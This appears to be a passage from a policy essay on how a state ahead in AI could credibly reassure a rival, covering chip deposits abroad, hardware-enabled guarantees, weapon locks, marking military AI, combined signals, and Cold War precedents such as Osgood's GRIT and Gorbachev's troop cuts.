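Money makes a poor deposit because the third party has to return it eventually, so a strategic sender could wait for repayment and then attack. AI chips can stay abroad indefinitely, since their owner can keep using them remotely to train and run models. If the owner breaks its promise, the host can seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest also consider returning the deposit a long time after the sender's AI reaches some threshold. That would protect the rival only for a limited period, but the rival could use the time to negotiate or catch up.

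In the running example, a strategic sender would gain 50 from dominance, so losing the chips would have to cost it at least 50. This assumes that the host is certain to act after a breach and that the chips are otherwise safe. Let *D* be what the chips are worth to the sender, *b* the chance that it loses them if it breaks its promise, and *k* the chance that it loses them even if it keeps its promise. The deposit deters the sender only if

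*D*(*b* − *k*) ≥ *V_D*,

where *V_D* is the value of dominance. If the host is only 50 per cent likely to act and nothing else threatens the chips, they must be worth 100. If a well-behaved sender also has a 20 per cent chance of losing them, perhaps to a greedy host or a regional war, they must be worth about 167.

Chips also lose value as better ones come out. If their value halves every two years, a deposit of 200 is worth 50 after four years. The sender would have to keep sending new chips, and the rival could treat an interruption in the shipments as a warning. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with the sender's economy, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to give up world dominance to avoid losing artefacts.

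The sender could copy the model's weights home before breaking its promise, so seizing the chips would take away only the computing power to run many copies and train successors. The deposit therefore has to be a large share of the compute that the sender would need to exploit its lead. A developer would also hesitate to run its best models on the deposited chips, because the host could steal the weights and pass them to the rival.

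A sender strong enough to dominate a great power could presumably overpower the host as well. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the sender would have to strike both at once. This is a good answer to a sudden attack, but it works less well against gradual coercion, because the host would have to decide when the sender had broken its promise while the sender was threatening it or offering it money.

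### Would a Gulf state be an independent host?

American companies already keep chips abroad for commercial reasons, and the largest such project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to build a data-centre campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The state-backed Emirati firm G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The two buildings that will house the first 200 megawatts are finished, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

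The campus gives an idea of the scale of an escrow, though nobody designed it as one. The first 200 megawatts equal about a tenth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Losing them would hurt OpenAI but would hardly deter a government from a bid for dominance. The full campus would have more than two and a half times OpenAI's capacity at that date, which would make it a much more serious deposit.

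The UAE could certainly take control of the site. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who is the president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). China might also trust the UAE more than it would trust Britain or Japan, because China is the UAE's largest trading partner, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* notes. But Washington had earlier restricted technology exports to the UAE because of its ties to China, which suggests that the sender is likely to distrust a host that its rival trusts.

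Whether the UAE would dare to seize the chips is much less certain. The campus is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which American aircraft use. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, from the promotional site UAE Preferred, reports that work on the campus sped up after the US government approved exports of advanced chips to G42, and that the computing power is meant for US companies. Seizing the chips would endanger the UAE's military protection and its supply of new chips. The UAE would also have to seize them just when the United States had become far more powerful. A Chinese official could reasonably put *b* close to zero.

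The war with Iran showed that *k* can also be high. In the first week of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target and showed its location on a map. According to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, the UAE is now redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground and with air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* concludes that the strikes created worldwide uncertainty about the resilience, sovereignty and security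 of such infrastructure.

A more convincing host would be a country that relied on neither great power for its defence and had no enemy likely to bomb the chips. The sender could also divide the chips among several hosts, which would be harder to intimidate all at once. Either arrangement would still require the American government to give up control over where its most advanced chips go and who can touch them, but its policy for several years has been to tighten that control.

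### Leaving data centres open to sabotage

A sender could also leave its rival able to punish it. A 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced mutual assured AI malfunction, a standoff based on threats of sabotage. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, keeping the standoff stable would require states to have clear escalation protocols, make their AI infrastructure transparent and build data centres away from cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability of this kind as one way to reassure a rival.

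A rival that can stop the sender later has less reason to attack it now. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the sender is strategic. It would lose 10 in a war now, 100 if it were exploited and 2 if it used sabotage, which would stop a bid for dominance four times out of five. If the rival were sure to notice a bid in time, it would lose 6.6 on average by waiting (0.3 × (2 + 0.2 × 100)), less than it would lose in a war. Waiting would still be better than war if its chance of noticing were above about 85 per cent.

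But the same exposure also lets the rival sabotage the sender today at little loss to itself, before there is any sign of a bid. With these figures, the rival's average loss from early sabotage would be 8 (2 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 100), so it would wait only if it had at least a 94 per cent chance of noticing a bid in time. A sender that exposed its data centres without showing what happened inside them could therefore invite the sabotage it hoped to avoid.

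A strategic sender could evade the arrangement by exposing its commercial sites and doing the important work in a bunker. Even sabotaging an exposed site would not destroy a finished model if the sender kept copies elsewhere.

Mueller's main objection is that a state cannot make its AI both as protected and as vulnerable as possible. The United States would also find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable enough, because the industry is large, has considerable spare capacity and belongs to several private companies. A government acting alone could decline to provide air defences or bunkers, but it could hardly order a company to leave its networks insecure. Weak security would also let in criminals and other states, and a spy who could sabotage a training run could probably steal the model's weights too.

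The two sides may already be more vulnerable than they would like. Patell and Guest mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that American agencies found inside critical US infrastructure, and suggest that China might already be able to cut the power to important data centres. A weakness that a state did not choose can also make its rival feel safer, but it isn't evidence of the state's good intentions, and the state will try to remove it.

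*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to disrupt by hacking or covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. That is a reason to agree on rules for such threats, but it gives a single sender little reason to lower its own defences.

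### The case for resilience

The opposite approach is to make AI projects hard to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They draw on Cold War measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down. An adversary would have less reason to attack if an attack would achieve little. The United States would also have less reason to fear coming second if it could withstand an adversary's AI weapons.

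Resilience is expensive. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that by 2030 the United States would need to invest at least $500 billion more than it now plans in AI computing capacity, plus $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. Mueller notes that a state pays most of these costs in advance and that an enemy can look for any remaining weak points. But spare data centres and better locks do not threaten anyone, so they alarm a rival much less than new missiles would.

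A sender's resilience is very weak evidence that its intentions are benign, because a strategic sender has at least as much reason to protect its data centres. A rival that is already afraid might even attack sooner, before the defences are finished. The rival's own resilience would reassure it more. A state that can repel cyberattacks and keep its nuclear forces safe has less to lose from another country's lead, which lowers the loss of 100 in the example. The sender could help by giving the rival purely defensive tools, such as software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital or power-grid computers.

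### Chips and models with built-in limits

A foreclosure guarantee would remove the feared ability altogether. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the most developed proposal of this kind, describes a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second processor that can check how the owner uses the chip and enforce rules. The rules might limit how much compute a training run may use or where the chip may operate.

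The value of such a chip depends on who can change its rules. The design allows that power to be held by the owner alone, by a quorum of states, or by some arrangement in between. If the owner alone can change the rules, the rival has little more than the owner's promise not to. A sender could instead give some of the keys to other governments, so that it could not loosen a limit without their consent. This would not require a treaty, but the sender would have to find keyholders the rival trusted.

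A chip can count operations far more easily than it can detect their purpose. It could enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but it could not easily distinguish a military officer asking a model to plan a route from a shipping clerk doing the same. A limit low enough to prevent dominance might also block the next commercial product. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers guarantees that would preserve a balance of power and others that would protect states' sovereignty. A balance of power looks much easier to express as a number than sovereignty does.

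The same work notes that someone would have to manage the millions of AI chips in use that lack these guarantees. These will gradually become obsolete, but for some years a strategic sender could put the new chips in its showpiece data centres and do its military fine-tuning on the old ones. The rival would also have to trust the new chips' design. A sender could publish the design and invite the rival's engineers to help develop it, but early versions may have to compromise on security.

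A model that refuses to help coerce other countries would be a more selective restraint than a ceiling on compute. In principle, guaranteed chips could also make such refusals harder to train away. If the chips ran only approved versions of a model, a version with the refusals removed would not run on them.

Hardware rules would do little about dual-use inventions, because the design for a new sensor or material leaves the data centre as an ordinary document.

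Guaranteed chips might do more to constrain successor models. If every large training run needed them, each new model would face the same limits without anyone having to fix a model's goals permanently. But the sender will also replace its chips, perhaps with ones that AI has helped to design, so the problem would return with the next generation of hardware.

### Weapons that cannot strike first

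A rival mainly fears what AI would do for the sender's weapons, so the sender could put limits on those weapons. Patell and Guest take up what the engineer Eric Drexler called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent. They stop a rogue officer but not a government that has decided to launch.

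An active shield would reassure a rival only if the rival knew that the lock was real, that the sender could not remove it, and that the sender was not producing unlocked replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the sender's arsenal, because an army that locked its coastal batteries but not its bombers could still attack.

The weapon must also detect that an attack has begun. Its owner would have a reason to feed it false evidence of an attack in order to fire first, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real attack so that the weapon stayed locked. If the two sides discussed what should unlock the weapon, each would prefer a test that it secretly knew how to fool.

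A simpler lock would check only the weapon's position. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. This lock would be harder to deceive, but it would also prevent retaliation, so no state would put it on weapons it needs for deterrence. The lock makes more sense for defensive interceptors and drones. A short-range interceptor that physically cannot reach the rival's territory would be even more convincing, because foreign analysts can estimate its range from tests without examining its software.

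Automatic degradation instead leaves the weapons free to fire, but a first strike would make the sender lose something important, for instance by triggering a switch that cuts power to its military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even this automatic penalty depended on governments to carry it out.

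A switch inside the sender's own systems would not depend on other governments, but it would give enemies a new target. A hacker could shut down American defences by faking evidence of an American first strike. An emergency override would prevent that, but a strategic sender could use the override too. Patell and Guest stress that these ideas lie far outside normal policy and that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today.

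### Why missiles and space rockets grew apart

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose something less drastic. They expect AI to make military and civilian machines harder to tell apart. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life-support systems, for example, so a navy could make one by fitting missile launchers to a self-steering cargo ship. But they think governments can choose to counteract this, and their main precedent is the history of long-range rockets.

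The superpowers moved their missiles into silos so that they would survive an attack, while their space agencies kept large rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. Neither government made the change to reassure the other, and the difference lasted because each design suited its users.

Civilian and military satellites became so similar in their capabilities that it is now difficult to distinguish peaceful uses from espionage or weapons. A sender can more easily separate military from commercial AI where military and commercial users already want different things.

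Military and civilian users have some different needs. A drone has to run its software on a small chip without a reliable connection, and armed forces want networks that nobody can reach from the internet. But both kinds of user want the most capable general model they can get. Military and civilian uses of AI may therefore separate, as they did for rockets, while the purpose of large training runs remains as ambiguous as that of satellites. The Pentagon already runs commercial models on separate, classified networks.

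The redesign of the Emirati campus resembles the missile silos. According to Stan, one proposal would put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. If only military computing went underground, foreign analysts could use that to locate it. But the plan would also bury or harden other sites, and the more sites it protects in the same way, the harder it would be to tell which ones are military.

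### Marking military AI

Vaynman and Volpe offer several preliminary examples of how military AI could be made recognisable.

| Measure | What outsiders could check | How a strategic sender could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic mark in every military model | Whether a model on show carries the mark | Use an unmarked commercial model |
| Special chips for military AI | Purchases, or the hardware during a visit | Rent ordinary chips from a cloud company |
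| Isolated military networks and development sites | Separate buildings, cables and power supplies | Train the model commercially and copy it across |
| Military systems that can explain their decisions | A demonstration or audit | Demonstrate one system and use another |

They want a group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, to adopt such standards together and deny military AI to anyone who refuses. One government could start alone, because it decides what its own armed forces buy. If the Pentagon accepted only marked models on separate chips, companies would have to supply them to keep its business. A cartel could also threaten firms that stayed out with the loss of foreign markets, and a single government has no comparable threat to make against its companies abroad. Vaynman and Volpe mention that American chemical companies faced potential losses of $600 million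 a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The first government to separate its military AI from civilian systems would pay for duplicate hardware, and its armed forces would get new commercial models later than they would like. It would also show its enemies where its military AI was. In return, it could offer foreign inspectors something definite to look at, and other countries might later adopt its standard instead of designing their own.

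It might also make its commercial data centres less attractive targets. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Iran might have struck the sites anyway to hurt the Gulf economies, but the military's presence gave it a justification.

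This benefit is also a reason to doubt the signal, because a sender with strategic aims would want to protect its commercial data centres too. It could move its routine military work to marked systems, leave its most important project unmarked and present the arrangement as proof of good faith.

### What an unmarked system proves

A mark identifies a system as military, but an unmarked system could be military too. If a strategic sender marked nine military models and left a tenth unmarked, the tenth would look exactly like a commercial product. Marking helps identify civilian systems only if something prevents the armed forces from using unmarked ones.

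One way to separate military from civilian systems would be to build weapons and command systems with chips that run only marked models. These systems could not run an unmarked model until someone replaced the chips, which would take longer and involve more people than copying a file. Inspectors could examine the equipment without seeing how any company trained its models. The chips would not stop an officer from asking a commercial chatbot for advice on an ordinary laptop and typing the answer into a command system.

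Another way is to designate some systems as civilian and have inspectors monitor them. In 2006 India published a plan to place 14 of its 22 nuclear power reactors under permanent international inspection in exchange for access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology. It kept the other eight free for military use. The inspections gave other countries good evidence that the 14 reactors were not producing plutonium for bombs, but no assurance about the other eight.

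A developer could make a similar offer by naming the data centres that serve only commercial customers and admitting inspectors to them. Their task would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors because a model's weights can be copied out of a data centre while the originals stay in place, whereas plutonium taken from a civilian reactor leaves a shortfall in the accounts.

Vaynman and Volpe also give three conditions for their cartel to work. Being first to build very powerful AI must not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries, blurring the line between military and civilian weapons must bring no large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose companies' secrets. A rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage believes the first condition is not met. It would expect a strategic sender to mark its systems only while doing so was useful, so it would care most about how many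 months the sender would need to undo any separation.

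## Combining the measures and reading the rival's response

If no single measure is strong enough to satisfy a worried rival, a sender can combine several weaker ones. A government might promise to keep a certain model from its armed forces, have the developer publish a compute account, and admit observers to check both. The rival then has to judge this evidence together with anything else it discovers.

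### What a package adds up to

The earlier example had a hundred senders, thirty of them strategic. Suppose all seventy benign senders adopt the whole package. Suppose also that a benign sender is 1.1 times as likely as a strategic one to make the declaration, 1.3 times as likely to publish a convincing account and 1.5 times as likely to get a clean report from the observers.

If the measures are independent, so that passing one makes a strategic sender no likelier to pass the next, the receiver can multiply the ratios:

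1.1 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1

About fourteen of the thirty strategic senders would get through all three. The receiver's suspicion would fall from 30 per cent to about 17.

Real measures are seldom independent, because one trick often defeats several of them. A sender that does its military work in a secret second data centre can publish an accurate account of the first and show observers round it. In the extreme case, every strategic sender that could satisfy the observers could also produce the account and the declaration. Twenty of the thirty would then pass every measure, and the package would provide only as much evidence as its strongest measure, a ratio of 1.5.

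| Evidence so far | Suspicion if the measures are independent | Suspicion if they overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Declaration | 28% | 28% |
| Declaration and compute account | 23% | 25% |
| All three measures | 17% | 22% |
| All three, then a contradicting discovery | 29% | 36% |

The result is fragile, as the last row shows. Suppose the rival finds an undisclosed air force contract, and such a discovery is twice as likely if the sender has a strategic aim. That halves the combined ratio and undoes nearly everything the package achieved. If the measures overlap completely, the rival ends up more suspicious than it was at the start. The damage could be greater still if the observers should have found the contract, because the rival would then also stop trusting their report.

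A sender gains most by adding a measure that fails in a different way from the others. Private interviews with staff would add more to a compute account than a second tour of the same data centre, since an engineer might know about a secret site.

### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower try to reverse the arms race by taking a long series of small conciliatory steps. He called the scheme GRIT, for a "graduated and reciprocated, unilaterally initiated, tension-decreasing system". The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his rules, which say in substance that the state taking the steps should:

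1. take bigger risks only as the opponent reciprocates;
2. vary the steps, both in kind and in place;
3. keep the opponent from predicting the next one;
4. sincerely intend to reduce tension;
5. announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form;
6. continue for a considerable time, whatever the opponent does at first and whatever tensions arise elsewhere.

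The first and last rules are compatible because the state keeps taking steps of the same modest risk until the opponent replies, and can then take a riskier one. Osgood also wanted the state to keep its ability to retaliate throughout, so that misjudging the opponent would not be fatal.

Much of this is a sensible way to produce evidence. A single trick is less likely to defeat varied steps, and a long series gives more chances to notice a change of policy.

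Two of the rules suit AI less well. Surprise is hard to arrange when observers need visas, and a sudden change at a data centre is alarming. The opponent cannot see whether the sender is sincere. The scheme also starts with small steps, which are the easiest for a sender with a strategic aim to copy.

President Kennedy's diplomacy in 1963 is the best-known example of something like GRIT. In a speech at American University that June, he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the two sides agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. The Soviet Union also held off on atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated the treaty that banned them.

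This supports Osgood less than it seems to. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. Khrushchev already preferred missiles to bombers, so he may have given up little. By the magazine's account, neither side made a concession that closed off a future option.

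The thaw stalled that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study the magazine draws on, found that the Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives. The United States had to match them or harm the improved relations, and it feared losing control of the process. West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming. A government that invites a response should therefore decide beforehand how far it will go if it gets one.

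### Gorbachev's test moratorium

At the end of July 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt. In December 1986, Gorbachev warned that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

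Gorbachev followed several of Osgood's rules closely. He announced the step in advance, invited a response and persisted for over eighteen months without getting one. But he asked for one particular response, an end to American testing, and the Reagan administration did not want to stop. It argued that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones.

Officials in Washington mostly treated the moratorium as propaganda. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and did not immediately need more. A Soviet leader with aggressive plans could have made the same offer at that moment and lost little. That objection became weaker with each extension, since Soviet weapons designers were falling behind on work that needed tests. But the Soviet Union could still resume testing within weeks, and the moratorium left its existing forces unchanged.

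Better monitoring did not settle the argument. In the summer of 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site with Moscow's permission. This was remarkably open for the time, but most officials in Washington already accepted that the Soviet tests had stopped and doubted that the halt revealed anything about Soviet aims.

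The moratorium had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though it gave way shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik that October. A sender can thus win over part of its audience without persuading the officials who make the decisions. Those officials may then dismiss the next step as another attempt to bypass them.

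### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that, whatever happened in arms talks, the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 (about a tenth) within two years. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and equipment for crossing rivers.

The last item was small but informative. NATO's main fear was a sudden armoured attack on West Germany, which would need tanks and bridging equipment near the front. An army that is only defending its territory can manage with less of both. Gorbachev was therefore giving up something that a strategic sender planning to invade would have badly missed, and satellites and Western military attachés could watch the divisions leave.

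The announcement astonished American analysts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency, told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted such a cut a week earlier. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, welcomed it.

The incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was more cautious. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. Sceptics also thought Moscow might only want time to repair its economy before competing again. The cuts were good evidence against another strategic aim but poor evidence against this one, because a government with this plan would also want to save money on tanks.

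Even so, they changed the debate in Washington, which the test moratorium had not done. In May 1989, after a long review, Bush proposed deep cuts in American and Soviet troops in Europe. Most of the remaining doubters were persuaded only that autumn, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, although a leader determined to keep an empire would have used force.

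By 1991 the two governments could exchange large unilateral steps quickly. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. There was no treaty and almost no provision for checking compliance. The exchange looks like a very successful example of Osgood's scheme, but it followed six years of accumulated evidence, and the failed coup that August had given both leaders a pressing reason to secure Soviet weapons.

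An AI developer's training pause is more like the test moratorium than the troop cuts, because it is as easy to end as the moratorium. To match the troop cuts, a sender would have to give up something specific to the use the rival fears, such as the staff and classified facilities that adapt models for targeting.

### How people read signals in the laboratory

Historical cases do not show how often sincere gestures fail, because nobody can be sure which leaders were sincere, but researchers running an experiment know which players are. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the two-round game based on Kydd's model, and collected 8,046 observations.

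The software paired players at random, and each player learned privately whether they had the payoffs of a benign or a hostile state. Players also learned the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After seeing the partner's first move, each player guessed the partner's type and stated how sure they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

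A cooperative first move was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, as the three trust levels suggest, benign players were at most 1.5 times as likely as others to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and more than 5 times as likely at the highest. Observers' trust also increased more after a cooperative move at higher stakes. But benign players were much less willing to cooperate when the stakes were highest.

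Middling stakes therefore worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts, but not very well. Benign pairs cooperated in the second round most often when the first round was worth 0.6 of the second, and even then only a little over 40 per cent of the time. When players started with high trust, the best result was 54 per cent. When they started with low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes.

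Many players were too suspicious. In conditions where a rational benign player should have cooperated at first, 43.4 per cent of benign players refused. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 of the second, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65. Where a cooperative move should have been good evidence of a partner's type, players who refused guessed that type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Players barely changed their behaviour with practice over a session.

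The experiment's subjects were students playing for a dollar a round. Officials may reason more carefully, but they also face much worse consequences if they trust the wrong state. The experiment's clear payoffs and known probabilities were unusually favorable to reassurance, so a state trying to reassure a rival should probably expect less success outside the laboratory.

### Readers who have already made up their minds

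A receiver's earlier views also affect how much it learns from a costly signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so costly signals pushed opinion further apart.

For example, one official might think there is a 15 per cent chance that the sender is strategic, while another thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If both thought a gesture was four times as likely to come from a benign sender as from a strategic one, their estimates would fall to about 4 and 27 per cent, bringing them closer to agreement. But if the second official thought it only 1.1 times as likely, the second estimate would still be about 58 per cent. The gesture would then have persuaded only the official who was less suspicious to begin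 with, leaving the two further apart than before.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a person who distrusts a government can have good grounds for thinking it would also fake a concession. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about the outlook of the people it hopes to persuade. For an American sender, this means finding out which Chinese institutions will assess the evidence and, before the results are in, what they would accept as a test.

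People may also be slower to recognise conciliation than aggression. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If the same is true of AI, a rival could react strongly to a report that one data centre had begun military work but hardly at all to a report that several had stopped.

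This result is hard to reconcile with the effect of Gorbachev's cuts. One explanation is that professional analysts looked at which units were leaving, while survey respondents saw only a proportion. A sender that publishes a single figure, such as the share of its compute used for civilian work, may be offering the less persuasive kind of evidence.

### Reassurance after an alarming event

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests that timing matters too. It models two groups that meet repeatedly. Each group is either normal, and prefers peace if the other side will keep it, or bad, and always fights. At each meeting, one side is an older member who remembers an earlier encounter, perhaps wrongly, and can pay to send the other side a private reassurance.

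If both keep the peace, a normal player gets 1. If both fight, it gets 0. If it strikes a peaceful opponent, it gets *g*, and if it keeps the peace and the opponent strikes, it loses *ℓ*. A normal player therefore keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is at least

*ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *ℓ* at 1, that is two-thirds.

In the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study, a normal group never gives up payoff to send a reassuring message after an encounter that seemed peaceful, but sometimes does after one that seemed hostile. Suppose the memory of a seemingly hostile encounter leaves it thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the other group is bad. It would then give up as much as 0.6 units of payoff to send the message. If sending the message took 0.3 units, a normal receiver would respond by keeping the peace three times out of four.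 If senders use the message in 60 per cent of such cases, the chance of conflict between two normal groups falls from certainty to 55 per cent.

The reassurance works only if its price is between 0.2 and 0.6. Above 0.6, no normal sender will pay it. Below 0.2, even a normal sender goes on to fight after sending the reassurance. Because bad senders sometimes send it too, it at most brings the receiver to the point where peace is barely worth the risk.

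Private messages of reassurance do not shorten a conflict that has already begun, because such a conflict ends only when one side mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens in a tenth of encounters, the conflict lasts ten encounters on average.

If a leak lets everyone learn the result of a reassurance, later generations can settle into permanent trust if it led to peace, or permanent distrust if it failed. Both outcomes are possible however small the chance of a leak. The paper therefore favours back channels, unless the public is ready to treat a first success as a reason for lasting cooperation. It also cites a study of documents from the Berlin crisis, which found that leaders often considered private statements more credible than public ones.

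A private message conflicts with Osgood's rule that each step be public. A sender who breaks a private promise faces no penalty from voters, but failure is harder to live down when the promise was public. The model probably exaggerates the lasting effect of a public failure, since its players remember only one fact, whereas governments keep archives and can find out why an earlier attempt failed.

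A sender could publish its declarations and compute accounts, since a long public record is useful, and save private messages for a shock. After the cryptography announcement of December 2026, for example, the United States could have privately given Beijing enough technical detail about the flaws to protect Chinese networks. A government that hoped to exploit the flaws would have been much less willing to do this, although few American officials would have approved the disclosure in either case.

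### Mueller's rules of thumb

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller offers three rules for anyone who tries to prevent an attack through reassurance and rewards.

Reputations matter and change slowly. Foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or act that fits what they already suspect. When a state's words and actions conflict, they will judge it by its actions. Mueller adds that racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but that restraint may not improve a state's image much.

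Deliberate vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to deter misconduct. Nuclear weapons may be a special case, because a few warheads can do so much damage.

According to the third rule, rewards, like threats, have credibility problems, because a government can abandon a peace agreement or cut off trade. Rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the arrangement. A yearly exchange of safety research meets these conditions better than a single large gift of technology.

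Mueller also warns that parts of a strategy can work against each other. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility, but it also improves the rival's ability to attack. Preparing to retaliate may deter an attack, but the forces needed to do so look threatening. Some measures avoid this problem. Mueller considers the ability to trace cyberattacks to their source plainly desirable, because it helps deter covert sabotage and threatens only those planning it.

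### How a package can backfire

Mixed messages are probably the most common failure. At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they worked. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even sell his country dairy equipment. China would reply the same way to an American promise to share the benefits of AI while Washington restricts sales of AI chips to China. A rival shows that it sees mixed messages when it answers the company's assurance by quoting the company's government. CSET recommends that officials fit their signals into a coherent strategy and consider the channel as well as the content, since signals sent together can reinforce or contradict each other.

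A measure can also make the rival more afraid of the sender's capabilities. The sceptical receiver from the earlier example, who gives AI a 40 per cent chance of producing a decisive lead, first puts the danger at 12 per cent (0.40 × 0.30), just above its limit of 10 per cent. The package cuts its suspicion from 30 to 17 per cent and the danger to about 7 per cent. But if an elaborate promise never to misuse a new class of weapons convinces the receiver that a decisive lead is 70 per cent likely, the danger returns to nearly 12 per cent, and the sender would gain nothing from having eased the suspicion. The sender could recognise this problem if the rival began asking about the weapon rather than the sender's policy, or began buying defences against it.

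Mueller advises a state that is ahead of an insecure rival not to oversell what AI will do for its own armed forces. The US government can only partly follow this advice, because companies have strong reasons to promise investors that AI will be transformative, and they are much more vocal about it than officials are.

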